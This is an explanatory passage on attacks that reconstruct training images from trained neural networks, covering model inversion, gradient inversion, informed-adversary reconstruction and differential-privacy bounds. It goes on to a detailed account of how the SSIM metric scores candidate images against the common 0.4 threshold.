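# Reconstructing training images from trained neural networks, and the SSIM threshold of 0.4

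## Neural networks, training images and what an attacker can see

A training-data reconstruction attack tries to recover individual training examples from a trained machine-learning model. With images, the attacker starts from a trained neural network and tries to produce a close match to a particular picture in its training set. Researchers have done this with classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and with image generators, which make new pictures. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered dozens of training images from small classifiers, using little more than the numbers that make up each network. Researchers usually measure how well an output matches a training image with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which has a maximum of 1, and a common rule of thumb is that a score above about 0.4 indicates a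 good reconstruction.

### Images and classifiers

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. US Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits. Each is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with one grey level from 0 to 255 per pixel, which makes 784 numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, in ten classes that include frogs, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with separate values for red, green and blue, which makes 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values, and an attack that works on CIFAR-10 may not work at that size.

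A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a score. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the kind of network that Haim and colleagues attacked, the numbers pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights. With only two classes, the network can return a single number whose sign gives the class, for example positive for vehicles and negative for animals.

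The main CIFAR-10 network in the 2022 experiments had two layers of 1,000 units and a single output, for a total of about 4.07 million weights. Its training set was 500 pictures, which contain about 1.54 million pixel values. There are enough weights to hold the pictures, but the count alone doesn't show whether the network stores them in a form that anyone can extract.

### What training does to the weights

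The weights start out as random numbers, and the developer then needs a measure of how badly the network is doing. That measure is the loss. For two classes, give every training image $x_i$ a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and write $\Phi(\theta; x_i)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$. The logistic loss on that image is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i)}\right).$$

An output of 0 costs 0.69. An output of 5 on the correct side costs about 0.007, and an output of 5 on the wrong side costs about 5. Gradient descent lowers the total by small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

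$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i \nabla_\theta\, \ell\left(y_i \Phi(\theta_t; x_i)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Every training image has its own term in that sum, and the term depends on the image's pixels. The final weights are therefore the initial weights plus a long accumulation of contributions from particular pictures, which is why it makes sense to look for the pictures there at all. Haim and colleagues ran a million such steps with the whole training set in each one. Developers of larger networks normally use a small random batch of images per step.

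Training error is the share of training images that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among images not used in training. The CIFAR-10 network above, which separated animals from vehicles, made no errors on its 500 training images but had a test error of 22.4%. A similar network for odd and even MNIST digits also made no training errors and had a test error of 12.0%. The losses differ even more. For the CIFAR-10 network, Haim and colleagues list a training loss of 0.000004 and a test loss of about 2.1. Some privacy attacks need only this difference between a network's behavior on its training images and on other images.

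The decision boundary is the set of possible images on which the classifier is exactly tied between classes. With one output, these are the images that score zero, and researchers use the size of the output as a measure of how far an image is from the boundary. For networks with more classes, *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) uses the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The training images closest to the boundary, called margin images, are the ones an attacker has the best chance of recovering from a classifier's weights.

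### How image generators differ

An image generator works in the other direction, taking in random numbers, often with a caption, and producing a full set of pixel values. To train a diffusion model, a widely used kind of generator, developers add random noise to each training image and adjust the weights so that the network predicts the noise they added. The amount of noise ranges from a faint speckle to enough to hide the picture. To make a new image, a user starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing some of the noise at each step. An attacker can collect many of a generator's images and check whether any are copies of training images, whereas a classifier returns only a handful of scores, from which the attacker has to work backwards to an image. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that reconstruction methods for generators therefore do not carry over to classifiers.

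### What an attacker may have

How hard a reconstruction is depends heavily on what the attacker has to begin with. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of these attacks, distinguish black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's internals. The literature uses finer grades than that:

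- Answers to queries. The attacker submits images and reads the scores, as any customer of an online service could. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes an attack of this sort, though on kernel methods, which score a new input by its similarity to the training examples, and not on ordinary neural networks.
- The final weights. The attacker has the finished network and knows how its layers fit together. In the strict version that *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) sets out, the attacker has no training images and does not even know how many there were.
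- The initial weights as well. Subtracting them from the final weights gives the total change that training made, and *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reconstructs images from that change. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) asks for less, namely the final weights and the initial values of the last layer only.
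- Gradients shared during training. In federated learning, several parties train one model together and exchange gradients so that the data can stay where it is. An attacker who obtains a gradient can invent an image and a label, compute the gradient they would give, and adjust both until the two gradients agree.
- Most of the training set. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, gave their attacker the final weights, the training algorithm and every training example except one, and asked for the missing one.

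Balle and colleagues call their attacker unrealistic. They chose it because a defence that holds against an attacker who knows that much also holds against one who knows less. They also note that a shared gradient is easier to attack than a finished model, because the gradient involves only a small batch of images, while an attacker with just the final weights has to undo the entire training run.

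An attacker may also have other images of the same general kind, such as faces collected from the web when the target model recognises faces. These images help the attacker but make the result harder to interpret, because a convincing face may then come more from them than from the target model.

Access to the final weights deserves the most attention because attackers can get it in ordinary ways. Developers publish models so that others can use or inspect them, a practice Balle and colleagues described in 2022 as increasingly widespread. Companies ship models inside devices and software, from which a determined person can extract them. Query access can also sometimes lead to weight access. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) reports recovering the weights of MNIST networks using only queries, including networks with up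 to 100 times as many weights as training examples. An attacker who did this could then run a weights-only reconstruction.

The initial weights are harder to obtain, but an attacker can get them easily in two cases. Many developers start from a public model and train it further on their own data, so the initial weights are public. Others publish code that includes the seed of the random-number generator, which lets an attacker regenerate the weights. Balle and colleagues found that knowing the initial weights made reconstructions significantly better, but that knowing the random order in which training used the images was not necessary. Success rates are therefore not comparable between attacks with different access, even when the reconstructed images look equally good.

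### Three senses of memorization

People often explain reconstruction by saying that networks memorize their training data. Buzaglo and colleagues observe that researchers have not agreed on a definition of "memorize", and at least three are in use.

In machine-learning theory, memorization usually means fitting the labels. Wen and colleagues give a definition by the theorist Vitaly Feldman, which scores an image by how much more likely the network is to predict its given label when the image is in the training set than when it has been left out. A frog mislabelled as a truck would score close to 1, since hardly any network would call it a truck without having trained on it. A typical, correctly labelled frog would score near 0. For a face classifier, they report a score of 1.000 with 1,000 training images and 0.301 with 20,000. Yet none of the ten reconstruction attacks they ran recovered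 a training set exactly, even at the smallest size. A failed attack does not prove that the images are absent from the weights, but a high memorization score is not evidence that anyone can extract them.

Another meaning is that the model reveals who or what was in the training set. Membership inference means deciding whether an image one already has was among the training images. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced a standard way of doing this. The attacker trains imitations of the target model on their own data, so they know which examples each imitation was trained on. They then train another model to predict, from an imitation's output for an example, whether that example was in its training set.

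The strongest meaning is that someone can recover the input itself. This can be impossible even where membership inference works perfectly. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a toy example. A data holder has n records of d random bits each, splits every record into pairs of bits, and publishes only whether the two bits in each pair are equal. Anyone who holds a record can check it against the published list. A record from the dataset always fits, and a random one fits with probability at most n × 2<sup>−d/2</sup>, which for 500 records of 100 bits is less than one in a trillion. But each individual bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and no attacker, however much computing power they have, can guess noticeably more than half of the bits in a record.

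An attacker could try to get around this by running the membership test on every possibility. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, prove that this works under certain conditions. Their attacker designs the data distribution and so has a finite pool containing all the training points. With 500 training points and an error parameter of 0.01, the pool in their basic theorem has 25 million entries, and a test with a low enough false-positive rate will pick out training points and almost never anything else. They extend the proof to exponentially large collections of possible data, where the attacker still designs the distribution. Outside such settings, they say, membership inference does not in general give reconstruction. An attacker facing ordinary images has no such pool and would have to test all of the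 roughly 10<sup>1,888</sup> ways to fill in an MNIST grid.

Differential privacy, the main formal defence, addresses membership, meaning whether a particular person's data was used in training. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small failure probability δ. Developers achieve this by adding random noise. NIST, the US standards institute, cautions that badly applied noise can weaken privacy or make the data less useful.

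Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on scans from patients at its cancer clinic and publishes the weights. If the network has only fitted the labels, it diagnoses those scans correctly, and an outsider learns nothing about any patient from that alone. If it reveals membership in the training set, an insurer that already holds a woman's scan could learn that she was a patient at the clinic and so probably had cancer. If the training scans can be recovered from it, a stranger who has never seen any of them could obtain hers, though perhaps without her name. (Model inversion, which searches for an input that the classifier responds to strongly, would more likely produce a blurry, typical tumour scan that belongs to no patient.) Which of these is worst depends on the data. With photographs shared privately on a social network, an example from Balle and colleagues, everyone may know who the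 members are, and the harm is that the pictures get out.

The hospital's choice of defence also depends on whether it needs to hide who its patients were or only their images. Balle and colleagues found that values of ε far too large to hide membership from their well-informed attacker still stopped their best reconstruction attacks. If this held for scans, a hospital that only needed to hide the images could add less noise and lose less accuracy. Their experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, so a hospital would have to test this on its own data.

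## Recovering one training image versus producing a typical image of its class

Whether a defence hides the training images depends on what counts as recovering one. An attacker can extract a recognisable face from a classifier without recovering any photograph in its training set. A candidate image is a reconstruction of a particular training image if it is closer to that image than anything the attacker could have produced without the target model, and the likeness exists because that image was in the training set.

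If an attack recovers a particular training image, and the developer had instead trained on a different picture of the same class, the same attack should produce a candidate that resembles the replacement and no longer the original. Not every experiment includes such a swap, but asking how it would turn out is a good way to distinguish this kind of attack from one that produces a typical image of the class.

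### Model inversion

Model inversion starts from a class label. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked classifiers that put names to faces. They used the AT&T database, which has ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people, and trained on seven per person. Their attacker knows a person's name and wants a picture of the face. The attack starts from an image of zeros and lowers the cost

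$$c(x) = 1 - f_y(x),$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's confidence that image $x$ shows person $y$. Each step moves the pixels a little way against the gradient of the cost, which raises the confidence. This is the gradient descent that developers use in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. The attacker takes at most 5,000 steps and stops early if 100 of them bring no improvement.

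The best images came from the simplest target model, softmax regression, which has a single layer of weights between the pixels and the 40 confidences. Each took 1.4 seconds on average. An MLP with 3,000 hidden units took about 21 minutes and gave only a faint outline of a face. Fredrikson and colleagues asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick the person out of five photographs or to answer that the person was absent. For softmax regression, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and they found the person in up to 87% of the cases where one of the five photographs showed them. Guessing would have given just under 20%. But the photographs of the targeted people were held out of training, so the workers could judge whether a candidate showed the right person but not whether it matched any of the seven training photographs.

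Softmax regression also makes it easy to see where the likeness comes from. Each training step changes the weights for person $y$ by

$$\Delta w_y = \eta \sum_i \left(\mathbf{1}[y_i = y] - f_y(x_i)\right) x_i,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$ is 1 for photographs of $y$ and 0 for all the others. So the step adds photographs of $y$ to the weights and subtracts photographs of everyone else, giving most weight to the ones that the classifier still gets wrong. When the attacker raises the confidence, the pixels move towards $w_y$ and away from a weighted average of all 40 people's weights. The result is a blend of seven pictures of one face, with the features that other faces share largely taken out.

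That works because the seven pictures show the same person. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* reports that for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where a class holds many different objects, none of the outputs corresponded to a specific training image, and people could not recognise them. The best of them, for trucks, looked vaguely like the average of all the trucks, and averaging trucks that differ in colour and face different ways does not produce a recognisable truck.

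*Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) repeated the face attack at successive stages of training. The candidate looked increasingly like the person's training photographs, and the attack worked as soon as the classifier generalised well. This fits the idea that inversion uses what the classifier has learned about a class. If the developer had replaced one of a person's seven photographs, the attack would still have produced a blend, only slightly different, so it fails the swap test even when the face is easy to recognise.

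An attacker can do this without the weights by changing each pixel slightly in turn and estimating the gradient from the confidences. This takes about 20,000 queries per step for these photographs. Against softmax regression, the attack took about a minute and gave images that looked identical, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that a single image from the MLP would take 50 to 80 days. Rounding the reported confidences to the nearest 0.05 prevented the attack from producing a recognisable face.

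### What a generative prior adds

With deeper networks, changing individual pixels often produces patterns that a classifier assigns to the class but a person would not. Wen and colleagues used Fredrikson and colleagues' method to make images that look like random noise, but a separate classifier assigned them to the intended class with confidence above 0.9.

In *The Secret Revealer* (2019), Zhang, Jia and colleagues dealt with this by restricting the search to realistic images. Their attacker first trains a generative adversarial network on public pictures. One half of it, the generator $G$, turns a random seed $z$ into an image, while the other half learns to tell those images from real ones, and the competition pushes the generator towards convincing output. The attacker then looks for a good seed instead of good pixels:

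$$\min_z\; \ell\left(f(G(z)),\, y\right).$$

Every candidate now looks like a face because the generator produces hardly anything else, which makes the results harder to interpret. The classifier's confidence depends on whatever distinguishes this person from the others in the training set, and many seeds may score equally well. The generator fills in the rest, such as hair, lighting and expression, from the public faces. A candidate can therefore be sharp and show roughly the right person but match no photograph the developer ever had.

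Some of the information in the attack's output comes from the classifier's weights rather than the generator. When Wen and colleagues replaced the attacker's public images with a different collection of faces, the results got only moderately worse. They also trained a classifier on a set in which some of the photographs had a black square in the bottom right corner, and the square appeared clearly in the attack's output. But many training images shared that square, so recovering it is much less than recovering one photograph.

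Much of the later work on inversion has explicit class-level aims. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, count an attack as successful if it produces realistic and varied samples that describe each class accurately. *DiffMI* (2025) concerns face-recognition systems that store a numerical summary of each enrolled user. The attacker only wants a picture with the right identity, and the people targeted need not be in the training set. Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, look for inputs that represent a class and score them with SSIM. They raised the SSIM by up to 51.8% by disturbing the thresholds at which the network's units fire. A paper can therefore report a better SSIM for its "reconstructions" without trying to recover an individual image.

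### Recovering the one image the attacker lacks

Gradient inversion does aim to recover individual images, but it uses gradients shared in federated learning rather than a finished model. The attacker adjusts an invented image $x$ and label $y$ so that their gradient matches an intercepted gradient $g$, for instance by minimising $\|\nabla_\theta \ell(x, y) - g\|^2$. Zhu and colleagues proposed this in 2019, and Geiping and colleagues (2020) compared the directions of the two gradients instead of their full values. The attack can fail even with the gradient. When Wen and colleagues ran the 2019 method on a deep face classifier, the average SSIM was between 0.03 and 0.04.

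Balle and colleagues attacked finished models and went after one specific training example. Their attacker has all the others, and for simple models that is enough to calculate the missing one exactly. Take logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights and a loss with one minimum. At the minimum, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. The attacker adds up the gradients of the known examples and gets a vector $v$, so the missing example must have the gradient $-v$. In logistic regression an example's gradient is the example itself, $x$, times a single number $r$, the error in its prediction. Hence $rx = -v$. If the model has an intercept, every example begins with a constant feature $x_1 = 1$, which gives $r = -v_1$ and

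$$x = v / v_1.$$

The calculation uses no image prior, and it works whether or not the model has overfitted.

No such formula exists for neural networks, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network, which they call a reconstructor, to do the inversion.

1. The attacker takes a few thousand other images. For each one, the attacker trains a "shadow" model on the known examples plus that image, using the developer's training algorithm and initial weights.
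2. The attacker trains the reconstructor to take the weights of a shadow model as input and return the image that went into it.
3. The attacker feeds the weights of the target model to the reconstructor, and the output is the candidate.

There were 10,000 known examples for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. Balle and colleagues trained 1,000 target models per dataset, each with a different missing image. The networks were small, with about 8,000 weights for MNIST and 55,000 for CIFAR-10. They had hardly overfitted, since training and test accuracy differed by less than 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 models were too inaccurate for practical use, with a test accuracy of only about 40%.

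They judged the candidates by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. To set a threshold for a low error, they found the closest picture to each missing image among all those the attacker already had, and averaged these distances. This baseline is demanding because a real attacker would not know which picture was closest. The table gives average errors, and the attack succeeded where the error is below the threshold in the top row.

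| Condition | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest picture the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees only output scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attacker sees only some layers | 0.0124 | 0.0257 |
| Target model uses ReLU units | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker does not know the initial weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The standard attack passes the swap test almost by construction, because the target models for a dataset differ in one training image and the candidates change with it. The likeness also does not come mainly from the attacker's other pictures. For CIFAR-10, Balle and colleagues built shadow models with images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and found a negligible difference. They needed about 8,000 shadow models on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 to get below the threshold. The easiest pictures to reconstruct had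 simple shapes on a constant background, and the hardest often had complicated backgrounds and colours.

The attack was harder on networks with ReLU units, the kind in the MLPs that Haim and colleagues attacked. More than 60% of the weights in such a network received no update from the missing image, and Balle and colleagues suspect that the final weights therefore contain less information about it. Not knowing the initial weights made the attack harder still. They tried to compensate with five million shadow models, using 500 different starting points for each of 10,000 images, but the error did not improve. It was hard even to detect whether the network had trained on an image, because its loss was nearly the same either way. This need not hold for every network, since Haim and colleagues recovered images without the initial weights from networks that they had trained for far longer on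 a few hundred pictures.

The method takes a lot of computation. The reconstructor for CIFAR-10 had 226 million weights, about 4,000 times as many as the network under attack. Balle and colleagues did not extend the method to several missing images at once, which they expect to be substantially harder.

### Bounds from differential privacy

When Balle and colleagues trained the MNIST classifiers with strong differential privacy, the reconstructor still produced realistic digits, but they were the wrong digits. Someone who judged the candidates by their looks would have thought the attack was working. Their formal definition avoids this by comparing the candidate with the missing image. Let the developer's training procedure $M$ produce weights $\theta$, and let $\pi$ be a probability distribution describing what the attacker believes about the missing image $Z$ beforehand. The procedure is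 $(\eta, \gamma)$-reconstruction robust if, for every set of known examples and every attack $R$,

$$\Pr\left[\text{error}(Z, R(\theta)) \le \eta\right] \le \gamma.$$

In words, no attack gets within $\eta$ of the missing image with probability above $\gamma$. An attacker might manage that by luck, so the definition needs a baseline. Write $\kappa$ for the chance that the best fixed guess, made without looking at the model, lands within $\eta$. Balle and colleagues prove that if training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (and δ = 0), then

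$$\gamma = \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the attacker wants only the four digits on a number plate in the missing photograph. If all 10,000 possibilities are equally likely, $\kappa$ is 0.0001, and with ε = 3 the chance of success is at most 0.2%. In a membership attack the attacker chooses between two possibilities, so $\kappa$ is ½, and at the same ε the formula gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. A level of noise that fails to hide membership can therefore still hide an image.

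The strength of this guarantee depends on $\kappa$. If the attacker knows only that an image of $d$ pixels lies in a ball of radius 1, then $\kappa = \eta^d$. For an MNIST-sized image and $\eta = 0.5$, the bound stays below 1 until ε reaches about 543. But if the attacker knows that the image is a handwritten seven, $\kappa$ is far larger, and ε must be smaller to keep the bound below 1. Balle and colleagues say that developers would have to check such assumptions for each application. They also prove a converse, that a procedure must satisfy differential privacy if it prevents exact reconstruction strongly enough, even when the attacker has narrowed the image down to any two possibilities.

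*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) tightened the bound for DP-SGD, the usual method of training with differential privacy. At each step, DP-SGD shrinks any image's gradient that exceeds a set length, adds up the gradients and adds random noise. The paper's attacker had every noisy gradient as well as the known examples. When ε was large, its error was orders of magnitude lower than the reconstructor's, but the attack only began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

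To see how close an attack can get to the bound, Hayes and colleagues made the task easier by giving the attacker a shortlist of images, one of which was in the training set. For each image, the attacker computes the gradient it would have produced at every step, takes its dot product with the noisy gradient observed at that step (after subtracting the known examples' gradients), and adds up the results. The attacker then picks the image with the highest total. With ten images on the list, this attack did almost as well as the new bound allows, whereas the bound of Balle and colleagues ruled nothing out at ε = 10 or 100.

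The same experiments show that ε alone does not determine the risk. With ε fixed at 4, the attacker chose correctly about 15% of the time when each step used 1% of the training images, and about 32% when it used 99%. The corresponding bounds were 20% and 35%. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time. Choosing from a list of ten is much easier than producing a picture, and closer to membership inference. This work estimates the bound by random simulation, which is a practical limitation. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023) addresses that limitation and gives the first bounds of this kind for training on the scale of ImageNet (over a million photographs).

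*The Secret Revealer* reports that differential privacy in its usual form is "of little avail" against model inversion. This differs from the results above because the two attacks need different information. To recover a missing image, an attacker needs the weights to depend on that one record, and differential privacy limits this dependence. The typical appearance of a class comes from many records together, and a classifier has to learn it to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model's vulnerability to their attack rises with its predictive power. Adding noise to protect individual photographs may therefore not hide what a person looks like if the training set has many photographs of that person.

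### Reconstruction of a whole dataset

Wen and colleagues' survey defines the task more broadly, as an algorithm that takes the target model and anything else the attacker knows and returns exactly as many images as the target dataset contains. Without that limit, an attacker could return every possible image, which would include all the training images but be useless. The attacker may generate extra images and discard some, but not by comparing them with the training set. Wen and colleagues point out that existing attacks often do use that comparison to report only the best matches, although a real attacker could not.

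They sort attacks by whether the training data stay fixed or change during training, by access to the model, and by what other images the attacker needs:

| Target data | Access | Other images needed | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire fixed training set | White-box | None | MI-Face, DeepDream, DeepInversion, Bias-Rec |
| Entire fixed training set | White-box | Same or similar kind | Revealer, KEDMI, PLGMI |
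| Entire fixed training set | Black-box | Same or similar kind | Inv-Alignment |
| Images behind an update | White-box, with gradients | None | Deep-Leakage |
| Images behind an update | Black-box | Same kind | Updates-Leak |

Fredrikson and colleagues developed MI-Face, Zhang and colleagues developed Revealer, and Haim and colleagues developed Bias-Rec. Wen and colleagues did not test the attack by Balle and colleagues because its attacker knows much more than the attackers in the other attacks.

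Wen and colleagues score a result by the average distance from each candidate to the nearest training image, and by coverage, the share of training images that are nearest to at least one candidate. By these measures, an attack that recovers only a few images accurately is not successful. This standard is reasonable for comparing methods but a poor guide to harm, because a patient whose scan leaks is no better off if the other scans stay hidden. Coverage does show a drop that quality alone would miss. As the face classifier's training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, coverage (with images matched by SSIM) fell from 100% to 38% for Revealer and from 100% to 19% for PLGMI, another attack that uses a generator. They conclude that current attacks tend to pick up general information about the training set.

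### Single-image classes, duplicates and averages

The 100% coverage at the smallest size may be a result of the scoring. That training set appears to have had one image for each of 1,000 people, and the scoring matches a candidate only with training images of its own class. Each candidate would then have just one possible match, so coverage would be 100% whatever the candidates looked like. MI-Face also reached 100%, with an average SSIM of 0.014.

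When a class has only one training image, the typical image of the class and the training image can be the same thing, so model inversion may return the photograph itself. Wen and colleagues found some sign of this. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o a training image and six candidates, each from a classifier with a different training set size, and asked which candidate was most similar. Over 1,000 images, Revealer's candidate from the classifier with the smallest training set won the majority vote 349 times, and the one from the classifier with the largest won 54 times. To test whether the attack had recovered the photograph, the developer would have to replace it with another of the same person, because removing it would also remove the class. The attack is recovering photographs if the candidate takes on the new pose and lighting, but only the person's appearance if just the face stays recognisable.

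The swap test can fail when the training set contains near-duplicates. Suppose a candidate resembles two training photographs taken a second apart. If the developer replaces only one, the other remains, so the candidate hardly changes and the attack seems to have recovered nothing. The developer has to replace both, so it is best to treat the pair as one item. If the attacker already holds one of the two, the error threshold of Balle and colleagues drops almost to zero, and even an excellent candidate may not fall below it. This is reasonable, because the attacker has learned very little. Duplicates also weaken differential privacy, which covers one record at a time. With $k$ copies of a training image, the bound $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $\kappa e^{k\varepsilon}$.

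An average of several training images can get a surprisingly good score. If any two of $k$ images differ by an MSE of $D$, their average differs from each of them by only

$$\frac{k-1}{2k}\, D,$$

which is a quarter of $D$ for two images and approaches half of $D$ for many. The average is always closer to each image than the images are to one another. On MNIST, an equal blend of a missing image and its nearest neighbour would have an MSE of about 0.0058, lower than the 0.0089 of the actual attack. An attacker could not make that blend without information about the missing image, so a score below the threshold is still evidence of a leak. But it does not show that the candidate depicts one training image. If the developer replaced one of the two pictures in such a blend, half of the candidate would follow the replacement and the other half would stay as it was. The attacker would have recovered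 part of both pictures, and whether that matters depends on what someone can still make out in them.

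## How the structural similarity index compares two images

Balle and colleagues judged their candidates by mean squared error (MSE), which can give a good score to a blend of two pictures because it treats every pixel separately. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, use a simple example to show that MSE is a poor guide to resemblance. Adding 20 to every pixel of a photograph, on a scale of 0 to 255, makes it slightly brighter. Randomly adding or subtracting 20 at each pixel of the original covers it in speckle. The MSE is 400 both times, because squaring removes the sign of the errors. The position of the errors doesn't matter either. Shuffling the pixels of two images in the same way leaves the MSE between them unchanged, although the pictures may no longer be recognisable.

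Many papers report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where $L$ is the range of possible pixel values, 255 for ordinary 8-bit images. Higher is better. PSNR makes it possible to compare images with different pixel ranges, but Wang and Bovik point out that it otherwise adds nothing to the MSE. The brightened photograph and the speckled one both have a PSNR of 22.1 dB. Their SSIM scores are 0.982 and 0.403.

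### The formula

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed SSIM as a way to predict how people would rate a damaged copy of a picture, for example after compression. They assumed that human vision is adapted to pick out structure, so they separated the pattern of light and dark from overall brightness and contrast. SSIM compares small windows at the same position in the two images. For one such pair of windows, $x$ and $y$, let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be the mean pixel values, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ the standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. The luminance, contrast and structure terms are

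$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_3}.$$

The luminance term depends mainly on the ratio of the two windows' mean brightnesses. It is 1 when the means are equal and about 0.8 when one is twice the other. The contrast term compares the standard deviations in the same way. The structure term is close to the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is high when the light and dark pixels fall in the same places.

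The constants prevent division by zero in windows that are black or flat. Wang and colleagues set $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, and called the values 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary". For pixel values between 0 and 1, this gives $C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$. With $C_3 = C_2/2$, the contrast and structure terms merge when multiplied, and the product of all three is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}.$$

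The window is 11 by 11 pixels and moves across the image one pixel at a time. A Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels sets the weight of each pixel in the window, so pixels near the centre count most. The score for the whole image is the unweighted average over all windows. The window can take 22 × 22 = 484 positions in a CIFAR-10 image and 18 × 18 = 324 in an MNIST image.

A score of 1 means that the two images are identical, and the lower limit is just above −1. *DSSIM* (2022) notes that scores are negative only when the covariance is negative, which means one window tends to be light where the other is dark. Negative scores are uncommon in practice, but *Understanding SSIM* (2020) calculates a score of −0.9964 for two checkerboards with opposite colours. A score near 0 can have several causes. In the same paper, a black image scores 0.0001 against a white one because of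 the luminance term, and uniform mid-grey scores 0.0036 against a fine black-and-white checkerboard because of the contrast term. The grey and the checkerboard can still look the same from a distance. Two windows with equal brightness and contrast but unrelated patterns also score about 0, and an image can average 0 because positive and negative window scores cancel.

SSIM is closer to squared error than its terms suggest. When two windows have the same mean, the formula rearranges to

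$$\text{SSIM} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2},$$

with the MSE taken over the window, using the same weights. So SSIM measures the error relative to the amount of contrast present. The same error costs a lot in a smooth patch of sky and very little across a sharp edge, and this is how two images with equal MSE can get very different scores. Wang and colleagues took a noisy picture with an SSIM of 0.30 and altered it step by step, keeping its MSE at 2,500, to find the best and worst scores they could. They reached 0.93 in one direction and −0.54 in the other.

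### One window by hand

Take two windows with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their means are 0.5 and 0.4, their standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.15, and their correlation is 0.5. The covariance is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.015. The luminance term is

$$\frac{2(0.5)(0.4) + 0.0001}{0.25 + 0.16 + 0.0001} = \frac{0.4001}{0.4101} \approx 0.976,$$

and the combined contrast and structure term is

$$\frac{2(0.015) + 0.0009}{0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0009} = \frac{0.0309}{0.0634} \approx 0.487.$$

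The product is about 0.48. One window is 20% darker than the other and has 25% less contrast, but nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from the correlation. A window can therefore pass 0.4, the usual threshold for a good reconstruction, with a correlation of only 0.5, which means that the pattern in one window accounts for a quarter of the variance in the other.

### Blank windows and handwritten digits

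Now take two windows that are both completely blank and equally dark. The means are equal, so the luminance term is 1. The standard deviations and the covariance are zero, so the other term is $C_2/C_2 = 1$. The windows score 1, the same as a perfect copy of a detailed pattern. If 60% of the windows are blank in both images and the remaining 40% score 0, the average is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6.$$

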